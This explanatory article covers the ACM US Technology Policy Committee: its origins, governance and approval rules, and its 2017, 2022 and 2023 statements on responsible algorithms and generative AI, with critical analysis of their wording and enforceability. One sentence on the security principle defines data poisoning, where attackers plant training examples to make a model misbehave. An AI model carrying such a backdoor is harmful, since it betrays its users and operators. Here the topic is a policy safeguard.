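# The ACM US Technology Policy Committee's Statements on Algorithms and Generative AI

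## What is the committee, and for whom does it speak?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, is a professional and scientific society for people who work in computing. It publishes journals, runs conferences and gives the Turing Award, the field's best-known prize. In July 2026 it had 110,000 members, according to Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO*. Its US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) is made up of volunteers who advise the US government and the public on computing policy. Their subjects include privacy, security, voting machines, copyright and, increasingly since 2017, algorithms and AI. ACM calls the committee the focal point for its dealings with all branches of the US government.

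Between 2017 and 2023 the committee published several statements on how organisations should build and use algorithms and generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code), some of them jointly with its European counterpart. All of them carry ACM's name, but the committee is much smaller than ACM, and its statements don't necessarily represent the opinion of ACM's members or of the computing profession. In *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee*, Medsker (2024), the chair at the time, counted around 200 members in mid-2024, roughly one for every five hundred people in ACM. Only some of those 200 could vote on what the committee published.

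### Origins and names

ACM set up the committee in the early 1990s as the U.S. Public Policy Committee, or USACM. Its founding chair was Barbara Simons, a computer scientist who worked at IBM, according to ACM SIGAI, the society's special interest group on AI. A 2017 column in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, traces the committee's prominence to the debates over cryptography and key escrow. Under key escrow, a third party (in this case the US government) keeps a copy of the keys that unlock encrypted messages, so that investigators can read them. The debates began with the proposal for the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose algorithm the National Security Agency had developed and classified.

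*Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (1994), by Landau, Kent and colleagues, came out on 30 June 1994. The panel that produced the 50-page study had worked for ten months and included officials from the National Security Agency and the Justice Department as well as a lawyer from the Electronic Privacy Information Center. ACM (1994) presented the study as a balanced account of questions that policymakers had to resolve. On the same day, USACM (1994) drew on it to urge the White House to withdraw the Clipper proposal and begin an open review, objecting to "secret processes and classified algorithms". USACM also complained that most of the public comments on the proposed standard had opposed it and that the government had ignored them.

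That split between one group explaining an issue and another taking a position on it has lasted, and it is still somewhat unclear who owns which text. ACM described the 1994 panel as one it had convened itself, but Purdue University's catalogue lists the report by Landau and colleagues as the work of a special panel of the policy committee, and ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Document Archive* lists it as a USACM report.

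By 2017 the committee had become the US Public Policy Council, still called USACM for short. It took its present name in 2018. USACM's *US Policy Arm of World’s Largest Association of Computing Professionals Releases Letter* (2018) still used the old name that April. A release of 2 July, which ran as Datanami's *Policy Arm of ACM Calls on Congress to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy* (2018), came from the "US Technology Policy Committee", followed by "USACM" in brackets. That same month ACM SIGAI's *ACM Code of Ethics and USACM’s New Name* reported the change and said that James Hendler of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute would be the next chair.

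### The US committee, the European committee and the council above them

The committee's structure changed along with its name. ACM SIGAI's post already placed the US committee under a "new ACM Technology Policy Council", but ACM did not announce the council and its first ten members until 20 September 2019, in a release that Clarkson University republished as *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019). The council oversees ACM's policy work worldwide. Under it, according to ACM, USTPC deals with policymakers in the United States and the Europe Technology Policy Committee (Europe TPC, formerly EUACM) deals with those in Europe. Neither regional committee answers to the other. In 2025, for instance, Europe TPC published its own recommendations on climate disclosure under the EU's AI Act and on greener data centres, both of which ACM (2025)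 listed in its summer newsletter.

"The ACM statement on algorithms" can refer to a text by any of several bodies. The 2017 Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability was originally USACM's own, and the European committee later endorsed it. By August of that year, Wright (2017), in *ACM US Public Policy Council to Host Panel on Algorithmic Transparency*, described it as a joint statement, and the column in Communications of the ACM credits both committees with the principles. The US and European committees wrote the next two together, and the global council issued them: the Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems on 26 October 2022, and the Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies on 27 June 2023. Medsker, in an August 2023 blog post as USTPC's new chair, lists all three bodies for each of these documents. USTPC alone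 issued a shorter statement on 6 October 2023 about systems that claim to detect AI-generated content.

### How a text gets approved

Under the current rules, ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (9 January 2025), a subcommittee drafts each document, and the whole of USTPC then reviews and comments on it. USTPC's Executive Committee and "ACM management" give final approval. Any ACM member in good standing may join a subcommittee if the chair agrees, but only as a general member, who can help write and discuss documents but cannot vote.

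USTPC's Executive Committee has five regular seats, for the chair, the vice chair, the immediate past chair and two members-at-large. (ACM as a whole has a separate Executive Committee of five of the 16 members of its governing Council [Crick, 2026, *New role*].) ACM's President appoints USTPC's chair and vice chair after consulting the chair of the Technology Policy Council, and those two choose the members-at-large. The chair also appoints the heads of the subcommittees. ACM's members can influence who runs the committee only by electing the President, who serves a two-year term.

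Six more people sit on the Executive Committee by virtue of their office: the chairs of the Technology Policy Council and Europe TPC, ACM's President, and three ACM staff members (the Chief Executive Officer, the Chief Operating Officer and the Policy Director). The procedures do not specify whether these six can vote, which matters because they would outnumber the five regular members. The procedures describe the seats that Executive Committee members hold on subcommittees as "non-voting", but do not use that term for the six.

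According to the annual report for the year to June 2024, an executive group of seven people and a "Secretariat" of 19 determined the committee's positions at that time. The Secretariat included seven former chairs, going back to Simons, with permanent seats, and the heads of the eight subcommittees (accessibility, AI and algorithms, digital governance, intellectual property, law, privacy, security and voting). The 2025 procedures have no Secretariat. Only the most recent former chair keeps a seat, and the subcommittee heads no longer take part in final approval. On paper, at least, fewer volunteers now decide the committee's positions, and ACM's management has an explicit role that the annual report did not mention.

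Medsker also wrote in that report that USTPC's positions reflect its own analysis and not necessarily ACM's. The approval rule weakens this disclaimer. ACM does not adopt the committee's positions as its own, but under the 2025 procedures its management can stop the committee from publishing any of them. A refusal would leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell whether management has ever used this power or treats its approval as a formality.

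The procedures also do not define "ACM management" or give grounds on which it may refuse. They require a majority of the Executive Committee to change the procedures themselves, but set no threshold for approving a document and do not provide for recording dissent. They also postdate all the main statements on algorithms and generative AI, so they cannot show who approved those. The committee's own wording has been inconsistent about whether it speaks for ACM. The April 2018 release, about a letter to Congress on Facebook's handling of personal data, says "ACM strongly calls for Congress" to act, but closes a few lines later with a notice that USACM's statements do not necessarily represent the Association's views.

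### Who holds the posts

ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023) names Larry Medsker, a physicist and AI researcher at George Washington University, as chair and Jody Westby, who heads a cybersecurity advisory firm, as vice chair, both for two years. ACM's records of volunteer posts show both terms ending in 2025, and the name of Medsker's successor is unconfirmed. An older version of ACM's page for the committee still lists Hendler as chair, with officers from about 2020.

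ACM's *Subcommittees and Chairs*, as posted online in October 2025, lists Jonathan Smith as head of the AI and algorithms subcommittee. Smith had earlier shared the post with Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University, who left the post in 2025, according to ACM's record. Matthews then became co-chair of the Technology Policy Council alongside Virginia Dignum. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026), which Medsker co-wrote, reports that the US Technology Policy Committee issued several official recommendations on AI during 2025.

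### What the committee publishes

Statements of principle, such as those of 2017, 2022 and 2023, are meant for everyone who builds, buys or regulates a technology. USTPC issues them without being asked, and they have no legal force. Comments are written submissions to a government body that has asked for public views on a rule, plan or question, and they make up most of the committee's output. Of the eleven principal products in the 2024 annual report, nine were comments or letters to federal agencies and two were free-standing statements. USTPC also files court briefs as an *amicus curiae*, a "friend of the court" who is not a party to the case but offers the judges relevant knowledge. A 2021 release on Newswise mentions one such brief, to the US Supreme Court in the computer-misuse case *Van Buren v. United States*.

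The Technology Policy Council, not USTPC, publishes TechBriefs, which are short technical bulletins on single subjects such as generative AI or data privacy. USTPC members do help write them, and six of the seven people who wrote the early 2024 bulletin on automated vehicles belonged to the committee. The stated aim of TechBriefs is to inform rather than to advocate for specific policies, but the distinction is less clear than that suggests. When ACM (2025) announced a bulletin on digital government, it advised governments without favouring a particular bill, writing that they "urgently need" to complete their digital transformation and must put safeguards in place as they do so.

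The claim in Medsker's 2023 post that ACM and USTPC are "non-profit, non-lobbying, and entirely apolitical" is also loose. Nothing in the committee's record contradicts "apolitical" if the word means backing no party or candidate, but the committee has taken sides on contested policy since Clipper. "Non-lobbying" is harder to accept. US tax rules for charities define lobbying as attempts to influence legislation, which excludes the comments to agencies and briefs to courts that make up most of USTPC's work. But in July 2018 the committee asked Congress to draft and adopt a comprehensive privacy law and gave nine goals for it to meet. Most people would call that lobbying, whatever its legal status. Advocacy was more explicit on an older page of ACM's website, which had a heading about "Advocating and Educating on Behalf of the Computing Community".

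The 2017 column also claims that the committee is free from the influence of product vendors and other vested interests. Its members work in industry, academia and government. Medsker's predecessor as chair, Jeremy Epstein, was an official at the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and the first Technology Policy Council included people from Google and Intel. Google also pays for the Turing Award's million-dollar prize. None of this shows that a company or an agency has shaped a text, and a committee of practitioners could hardly exclude people because they have employers. Still, the operating procedures have no rule on conflicts of interest, so the claim rests on ACM's general policies and the members' conduct.

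### Algorithm, bias and opacity

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. A person can write a very simple one, such as "Refuse the loan if the applicant earns less than a set amount." In machine learning, programmers instead supply many past examples, and a training process adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs fit those examples. The committee uses "algorithmic system" for both, meaning any computer system that makes or recommends decisions. The examples in the 2017 column are decisions about who gets a loan, whose résumé a person reads and how long a prison term should be.

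Algorithmic bias means that a system's mistakes or burdens fall systematically, and without good reason, more on some groups than on others. The cause is often the data. If loan officers used to turn down applicants from certain districts, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same. Deleting sensitive facts from the data may not help because, as the column points out, a system can infer gender, race or disability from other information. In a passage that ACM SIGAI quotes, USTPC has written that the results can go well beyond inconvenience to "profound injury".

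Opacity means that the people affected by a decision, and sometimes the people who run the system, cannot find out how it reached its result. One cause is secrecy. The Clipper algorithm was opaque because the government had classified it, and a company may treat its software as a trade secret. The other cause is complexity, which disclosure does little to address. Someone who could inspect every number in a large neural network (a machine-learning model made of many layers of simple connected units) might still be unable to say why it turned down one applicant and accepted another. In 2017 the column listed explaining such networks to technologists and policymakers among the problems that still needed research.

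## What do the 2017 and 2022 statements ask for, and what changed between them?

USACM approved its first statement on algorithmic bias and opacity, the two-page Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability, on 12 January 2017, and its European counterpart approved the same text on 25 May. The full text, with both dates, is attached to ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), which USTPC sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology that August. In ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), Stuart Shapiro, then USACM's chair, conceded that following the statement's seven principles could not guarantee unbiased algorithms, but thought they would keep professionals alert to bias.

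The 2022 Statement, dated 18 October, is about three times as long as the 2017 one. It contains nine principles, four general recommendations and a discussion of trade-offs (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*). Its lead authors were Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist then at Northeastern University, and Jeanna Matthews. The pairing in the table largely follows one that Baeza-Yates presented in Vienna (2023, *Responsible AI*).

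| 2017 principle | Who should do what | 2022 principle | Who should do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Everyone involved, from owners to users, should know about possible biases and the harm they can do | Legitimacy and competency | Designers should have authority, management skill, expertise in the field and a scientific basis; someone (unnamed) must assess legal and ethical risks |
| Awareness | As above | Minimizing harm | Everyone involved should know about possible errors and biases; organisations should routinely assess their systems for harm and reduce it |
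| Data provenance | Builders should describe how they collected the training data and explore its possible biases | Security and privacy | Nobody named; good practice throughout a system's life "can" reduce the risk of attack |
| Data provenance | As above | Transparency | Developers are encouraged to document their choice of data, variables and models; they should document their checks for bias and help outsiders test the system |
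| Explanation | Institutions are encouraged to explain both the procedure and the specific decision | Interpretability and explainability | Managers are encouraged to do the same |
| Validation and testing | Institutions should validate their models and routinely test for discriminatory harm; they are encouraged to publish the results | Maintainability | Someone (unnamed) should collect evidence that the system is sound throughout its life |
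| Access and redress; auditability | Regulators should encourage ways to question decisions and obtain redress; someone (unnamed) should record models, algorithms, data and decisions | Contestability and auditability | Regulators should encourage the same; managers should make sure the records exist |
| Accountability | Institutions should answer for decisions made by their algorithms, even ones they cannot explain in detail | Accountability and responsibility | Public and private bodies should answer for the whole system in use, and document how they will fix problems and when they would stop using it |
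| None | | Limiting environmental impacts | Someone (unnamed) should make systems report estimated emissions and keep them reasonable |

Some of the pairs match only loosely. The 2017 demand for routine tests for discriminatory harm reappears mostly under "minimizing harm" rather than maintainability. The encouragement to publish the results of those tests has no direct counterpart in 2022. Instead, the 2022 Statement asks developers to let third parties test their systems, for example by giving them access and dropping contract terms that discourage them from publishing what they find. This is arguably better, since a company has an interest in how its own tests turn out, but it depends on outsiders having the time and money to test.

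### A test before anyone builds

The largest addition in 2022 is the principle of legitimacy and competency. It applies when an organisation is still deciding whether to build a system, whereas the 2017 principle of awareness asked people to know about bias in a system they were already building or using. A footnote in the 2022 statement is the closest either document comes to banning a kind of system. It says that projects with no clear scientific basis "should not be deployed", and gives the example of inferring personality traits from facial images.

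Baeza-Yates explained the thinking in a 2024 PyCon DE keynote, *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*. Researchers have claimed to predict criminality, sexual orientation and political views from photographs of faces. By Baeza-Yates's account, one system predicted political views correctly about 70% of the time, but it may have been relying on features such as beards, which have nothing to do with the shape of a face. So a system can beat chance on its test data and still have no scientific basis for its intended use.

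The requirement of authority is separate from whether the science is sound. Baeza-Yates's example is a pair of French high schools that installed surveillance cameras. A court ruled against the schools because they had no power to make that decision, could not get valid consent and had chosen a remedy out of proportion to the problem. The PyCon DE keynote also includes the advice never to audit an illegitimate system, because the audit would make it look respectable. On this view, good records and high accuracy do not make an illegitimate project acceptable.

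### Upkeep, emissions and explanations

Maintainability means keeping evidence that a system still works: its requirements, changes to its design, test results and a log of errors found and fixed. A model that is sound at launch can go wrong later because it is used on different people or in different conditions. Baeza-Yates and Matthews give the example of a face-recognition system that an organisation starts using on a different population from the one in its training data. The 2017 column in Communications of the ACM had already described validation and testing as "ongoing".

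The environmental principle was new to ACM's list, though not to the field. *Responsible AI & AI Governance* (Baeza-Yates, 2026) places it alongside sustainability principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and the UN agency UNESCO adopted in 2021. The ACM principle calls for estimates of the carbon emissions from both training and running a system. Emissions should be "reasonable" for the accuracy that the task needs, but the principle gives no figure or method for deciding what is reasonable.

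The 2022 Statement also distinguishes interpretability from explainability, which the 2017 principle of explanation had covered together. Interpretability concerns the procedure. For example, a bank might tell the public how its model weighs income, debts and past repayments. Explainability concerns a single decision, as when the bank tells an applicant that missed payments led to the refusal. The statement warns against after-the-fact rationalisations, which are plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. It adds that in health care a wrong explanation may be worse than none, because one symptom can point to many illnesses.

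Matthews seems to have changed position on the trade-off between explainability and accuracy. *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2020) says there is "often" such a trade-off, while the 2022 statement says that in many cases there is none. The two claims are compatible, but the emphasis has changed, and the 2022 wording makes it harder for companies to defend an opaque system by arguing that it performs better.

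### Transparency and trade secrets

The word "transparency" was in the title of the 2017 Statement but not among its seven principles, which Baeza-Yates recalled noticing "right away". In 2022 it became a principle of its own, and the committees wanted more transparency where more is at stake. They recommended "impact tiers", with stricter requirements for systems that put lives at risk or that operate in regulated areas such as hiring, housing and credit, but did not say how many tiers there should be or how to divide them. The recommendation is slightly at odds with Baeza-Yates (2023), *An Introduction to Responsible AI*, which criticised the four risk categories of the EU's proposed AI Act on the grounds that risk is a continuous variable, an objection that applies to impact tiers too.

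The 2017 text said that public scrutiny of training data gives the best chance of correcting errors, but accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system could justify limiting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". The 2022 text keeps this exception, but adds that such concerns should not justify limiting third-party scrutiny or excuse developers from admitting and repairing errors. It also drops the words "and authorized". This change may be only editorial, but it could make it harder for a company to exclude critics by deciding who is authorised.

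Matthews had described two cases in which secrecy hid mistakes. In New York City, defence experts in criminal cases could not see the source code of FST, a program for matching DNA samples to suspects, for years. When a court allowed a review, the expert found poor software quality and undisclosed methods that discarded data that might have helped the defence. In Idaho, officials who were asked to explain cuts in Medicaid benefits (public health insurance for people on low incomes) first claimed trade secrecy. Forced disclosure later revealed incorrect input data and basic statistical flaws in the formula.

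### How firm are the demands?

Most of the demands in both statements use the word "should", and where the committees chose another verb, they did not consistently make it stronger in 2022. Both statements "encourage" explanations. The column in Communications of the ACM was firmer than the statement it described, saying that an algorithm's logic "must be communicable in human terms". Both statements also say that regulators "should encourage" ways for people to obtain redress, which falls short of giving anyone a right to it. The demand for documentation covers more in 2022 but is weaker. The 2017 statement says builders "should" keep a description of how they collected their data, while the 2022 statement says developers "are encouraged" to document how they selected data, variables and models.

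The demand for audit trails, by contrast, became firmer. In 2017 the committees wanted records kept in case of suspected harm. In 2022 they wrote that policymakers "should mandate" audit trails, and ACM (2022) repeated this among the four recommendations in its announcement. They also wanted independent verification to be compulsory for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being. If only one demand is to be firm, records are a sensible choice, because nobody can check the rest without them. But the last page of the 2022 statement is less firm, calling for public policies to "require, or at least encourage" impact assessments, explainability and auditability.

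Under the principle of legitimacy, legal and ethical assessments "must be conducted", but the sentence doesn't specify who must conduct them.

### Why the most accurate setting may be the wrong one

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that a system gets right. According to the 2022 Statement, the most accurate setting is rarely the most desirable. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are true cases, meaning they have a disease or have committed a crime, and three systems try to find them.

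| System | People flagged | Rightly flagged | False alarms | Cases missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 99.3% |
| B | 290 | 90 | 200 | 10 | 97.9% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 99.2% |

System A makes the fewest mistakes, with 70 compared to 210 for B and 80 for C. But all three scores are high mainly because true cases are rare. A system that flagged nobody would be 99.0% accurate, which is better than B.

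Accuracy also counts every mistake as equally bad. In disease screening, a false alarm usually means a second test, while a missed case can mean a death. Baeza-Yates once asked a doctor how many healthy people it was worth seeing to avoid missing one who was ill, and the doctor said ten. If one missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, the total harm is 610 for A (10 false alarms plus 60 misses at ten each), 300 for B and 800 for C, so B is the best choice even though it is the least accurate.

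In criminal justice the weights are reversed. The English judge William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false alarm counts as much as ten misses, A scores 160, B 2,010 and C 80, so C is best.

A is still the best of the three whenever a miss is between 0.5 and 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than "rarely", which is that accuracy alone cannot settle the choice. Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. The 2022 Statement leaves that decision to professionals, who should use their knowledge of the field and consult the people affected.

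### Are the principles too vague, or too easy to ignore?

"Socially legitimate" is the vaguest phrase in either statement. Designers should be "widely regarded" as socially legitimate by the people their system affects, but the committees don't say how to measure this or settle disagreements. Landlords and tenants, for example, may well disagree about software that screens tenants. The wording also requires the designers to be legitimate rather than the system, which is probably a mistake.

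The objection has less force against the more technical demands. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), which deals with robots and other machines that act in the physical world, finds ACM's transparency and accountability principles phrased technically enough that software might check compliance automatically. An inspector can establish, for example, whether a company kept a log of its errors. The 2022 revision added both vague demands (legitimacy and "reasonable" emissions) and checkable ones (error logs and emissions estimates).

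A second objection is that nobody has to follow the principles. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the seven principles of 2017 as a form of professional self-regulation. But self-regulation is weak in computing, because programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to work. As *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) points out, the worst ACM can do to a member is expel them, and an expelled member can carry on working. Most of the demands also fall on institutions and regulators, which ACM cannot expel.

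The best-known experiment in this debate concerns a different ACM document, the Code of Ethics, which sets out how individual computing professionals should behave. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the backbone was the ACM Code, saw a short version of it and could open the full one. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure".

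Seeing the Code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. In one, based on a dispute over self-driving car technology, participants could download data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the Code chose to download the data, compared with six of the 56 who did not see it.

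A study with groups of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and this one measured people's stated intentions rather than their behavior. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the Code adds to a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, with several finding that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

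More importantly, the experiment tested the Code, not the 2017 or 2022 Statement. A law requiring audit trails could work even if no developer had read the principles behind it. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the result as part of a case for regulation. They also describe a study of three Finnish healthcare start-ups that is closer to the statements' subject. The developers there recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it, and one account of their responsibility was "to keep the project on schedule". Three companies are a small sample, but many others may well work this way.

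The 2017 column argued that self-regulation requires agreement on the relevant standards, and offered the principles as a contribution to that agreement. If policymakers preferred to regulate, the principles could guide regulation, as the Code of Fair Information Practices had guided privacy law for decades. Matthews added that the seven principles were meant to make oversight possible by producing systems that others can inspect and compare with whatever ethical standards apply, not to set specific ethics for those systems. Matthews also suggested that employees could cite the statement when asking their organisations to invest in explanations.

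This is a fair answer to the criticism that the principles are vague, at least for the 2017 text, but a weaker one to the criticism that they are voluntary, because a company can refuse an inspection.

Matthews's article also explains why the market may not make the company act. The buyer of a system and the person it judges often have different interests. A prisoner who reports an error in criminal justice software may hear only "you're just complaining because you are guilty", and the vendor loses no sale by ignoring the report. The 2022 statement added this argument. In it, Baeza-Yates and Matthews wrote that market forces were unlikely to make companies weigh risks to individuals and society against their own interests, so public policy was necessary.

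That largely concedes the objection about voluntary principles. Baeza-Yates went further in a 2023 keynote, calling principles and governance only the first step. He argued that regulation should cover all algorithmic systems, because companies could otherwise escape it by claiming not to use AI. His example was the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to false accusations against about 900 local postmasters. The software was not AI, but the 2022 principles would have applied to it because a footnote extends them to systems that do not use machine learning. The committees proposed no particular law and left the question of who should be liable for such harm to "law and public policy".

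## What did the committee add for generative AI?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks after the Technology Policy Council issued the 2022 Statement. The council issued the 2023 Principles the following June. Their lead authors were Jeanna Matthews, Alejandro Saucedo and Ravi Jain, the chair of the council's working group on generative AI.

In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Matthews explained the need for these additions by contrasting two ways of using ChatGPT. People can catch its mistakes when they ask it to polish text on a subject they know well, but not when they ask about something unfamiliar and it "makes up stuff". A bank's loan-scoring model has one job, which its builders can describe and test, whereas a chatbot's users choose what to use it for. Matthews therefore wanted the companies that release such systems to tell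 people which uses are safe.

The document has eight principles, four of them new and four adapted from 2022. *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, includes several details that ACM's announcement left out.

| 2023 principle | Origin | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployment and use | New | Law should limit uses where necessary to minimise harm; providers should assess risks and consider a scale from "unacceptable" to "minimal" |
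| Ownership | New | Intellectual property law should protect human creation without restricting access to permissible data too much |
| Personal data control | New | People should be able to opt out of having their data used to train a system |
| Correctability | New | Providers should keep public repositories where people can note errors and, optionally, corrections |
| Transparency | Adapted | Applications should disclose that they use generative AI, particularly when they simulate humans |
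| Auditability and contestability | Adapted | Providers should make it possible to record models, algorithms, data and outputs |
| Limiting environmental impact | Adapted | Generative models will probably emit more carbon than traditional ones, so providers should reduce the impact where possible |
| Heightened security and privacy | Adapted | Providers should reduce new risks, such as malware in AI-generated code |

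The committees also reaffirmed the other five principles of 2022 as originally worded: legitimacy and competency, minimizing harm, interpretability and explainability, maintainability, and accountability and responsibility.

Transparency changed the most of the adapted principles. In 2022 it required developers to document their choices of data and models and help outsiders test the result. In 2023 the emphasis is on telling people that they are dealing with generative AI. A company can do that with a line of text on the screen, which is useful but doesn't explain how the company chose its training data.

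The change to auditability is smaller. The 2022 principle called for records of decisions, and the 2023 one calls for records of outputs, because a chatbot mostly produces text that someone else acts on. Keeping those records can mean storing people's private conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of personal data control. The security principle covers "poisoned" training data, which are examples an attacker plants to make a model trained on them misbehave.

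The ownership principle raises questions more than it sets a rule. Jain asked who owns AI-generated output and who is liable for it: the maker of the underlying model, the company that runs the service, or the creator of the material it derives from. Jain said lawmakers needed to work this out "pretty quickly".

### Who decides whether a high-risk system may run?

The document's most demanding requirement comes under limits on deployment. The committee says no high-risk AI system should operate without "clear and adequate safeguards", including a "human in the loop" (a person who can check or stop what the system does). The system's stakeholders must also have reached a "clear consensus" that the good it does will "substantially" exceed any harm it might cause. This covers all high-risk AI, generative or not. It also reverses the usual burden of proof, because even a system that nobody has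 shown to be harmful could not operate until its supporters had made the case for it.

The committees did not say who should judge whether stakeholders have reached consensus. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Managers, nurses, insurers and patients are all plausible stakeholders. If consensus requires everyone to agree, any one of these groups can block the system, but if it requires only a majority, the others can outvote the patients, who would be harmed by the software's mistakes. The committees also did not define "high-risk", "adequate" or "substantially". Providers are supposed to assess the risk, so the hospital's supplier might be the first to decide whether the rule applies to its own product, and it would have an interest in a low rating.

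Matthews's comments in BigDATAwire suggest that the authors expected regulators to settle these questions. Matthews wanted the United States to follow the EU's proposed AI Act, with its hierarchy of risk levels, and to make risk management compulsory for the most dangerous uses. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not require stakeholders to agree that the benefits are worth it, and that part of ACM's demand remains untested.

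The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee (2024) later asked for some of the precision that the Principles lack. Responding to a consultation on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it recommended that the European Commission specify, if possible, which processes are a "MUST/SHOULD/COULD" at each level of risk. It also warned that many risks can arise in models outside the top category when their makers don't follow good practice.

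"Human in the loop" needs the same treatment. A nurse who has ten seconds to approve each of the software's rankings is in the loop, but will probably approve nearly all of them. Matthews's distinction between the two kinds of ChatGPT user would make a better standard. The person would need the time and expertise to tell when the output is wrong, and the authority to overrule it.

### The warning of catastrophic harm

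The introduction to the Principles, which ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* reproduces, warns that generative AI could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice". The published summaries of the eight principles do not specifically address catastrophic harm. They do not define it, set a test for dangerous abilities that a model should pass before release, or provide a plan for an emergency.

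Some of the general demands would help. A regulator could put a potentially catastrophic system in the "unacceptable" category, and the reaffirmed principle of accountability already called for organisations to document when they would stop using a system. But that principle concerns systems in use, and a model could do serious damage during development, for instance if someone stole it. The introduction does call for great care in "researching" and "developing" these systems as well as in using them.

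Matthews's advice to focus regulation on systems with the "highest severity, highest probability" of consequences also fits catastrophic harm poorly. The probability of a catastrophe may be low or unknown, so a regulator looking for both high severity and high probability could overlook it. ACM did not join the groups that were calling for a pause in AI research at the time. The council's bulletin on generative AI that summer went further than the Principles in one respect, by calling for a rapid, internationally coordinated response to large-scale risks.

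### Can people take their data back?

Matthews defended personal data control by comparing data collectors to a housecleaner. People who hire a cleaner accept that the cleaner will see their private rooms, but if they learned that the cleaner was photographing their closets and papers for some other purpose, they would say "get out of my house". The analogy supports a stronger rule than the opt-out in the Principles, though. Most people would expect the cleaner to ask before taking any pictures, whereas an opt-out lets the cleaner take them until somebody objects. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommended moving from opt-out to opt-in for this kind of data collection.

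Timing is the main practical difficulty. A company can delete a person's records from its dataset before training, but afterwards no single number inside the model holds that person's information. Rasin (2025), writing about copyright holders, argues that it is "already too late" by the time they can opt out, and that a real opt-out would require companies to retrain their models each time someone used it. The same applies to personal data. A company could collect objections and leave the data out of its next model, but the current model would not change.

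Researchers are looking for ways to make a model "unlearn" information without retraining it from scratch. Five months after the Principles called for opt-outs, the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee's *Response to US Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023) listed unlearning among the unsolved problems of AI. A company can also filter a model's answers so that it doesn't discuss a particular person. That may be enough for someone who wants to stay out of a chatbot's replies, but the information is still in the model.

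Companies have made the same complaint to the ICO, the UK's data protection authority. Its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that developers and industry bodies consistently said people's rights were difficult to honour once their data was part of a training set. One large developer wanted the businesses that deploy its models to take most of the responsibility, while respondents from the creative industries put it chiefly on developers. The developers had an interest in making the duty sound impractical, but the technical difficulty is real. The principle also leaves open who should act, because it is addressed to "systems" and not to any company.

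Even an opt-out that worked technically would protect few people if few knew about it. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, which is about creative works, cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said that AI companies must ask copyright holders for permission before using their work. The internet company Cloudflare found something similar among website owners who take action on AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Of these owners, 85.2% block the crawlers and 10% allow them. Yet few creators use the available opt-outs, and the article attributes this to creators not knowing that they exist.

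Awareness is likely to be even lower for personal data. A songwriter knows which songs to protect, but someone whose name and address appear on a web page that another person wrote may never have seen the page, let alone know which companies have copied it. The 2023 demand therefore still describes what many people want, but an opt-out is a weak way to provide it.

### Public lists of errors

The principle of correctability has been tested less. The 2022 principle of maintainability already called for a log of errors found and fixed, and the 2023 principle would have providers keep a public repository of errors. The obvious model is software engineering, where public lists of bugs and security flaws have existed for decades.

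Those lists work because a bug usually has a definite location and other people can reproduce it. A chatbot's false statement often has no definite location and is hard to reproduce. The same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, and the provider may replace the model before anyone reads the report. The error is also harder to fix. An engineer can correct a faulty line in a program, but reporting that a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a politician doesn't change the model until its developer retrains it or connects it to a corrected source.

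A public repository could also do harm. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, an entry describing the error would repeat the accusation in public. Providers could leave out names, but that would make the entry harder to check.

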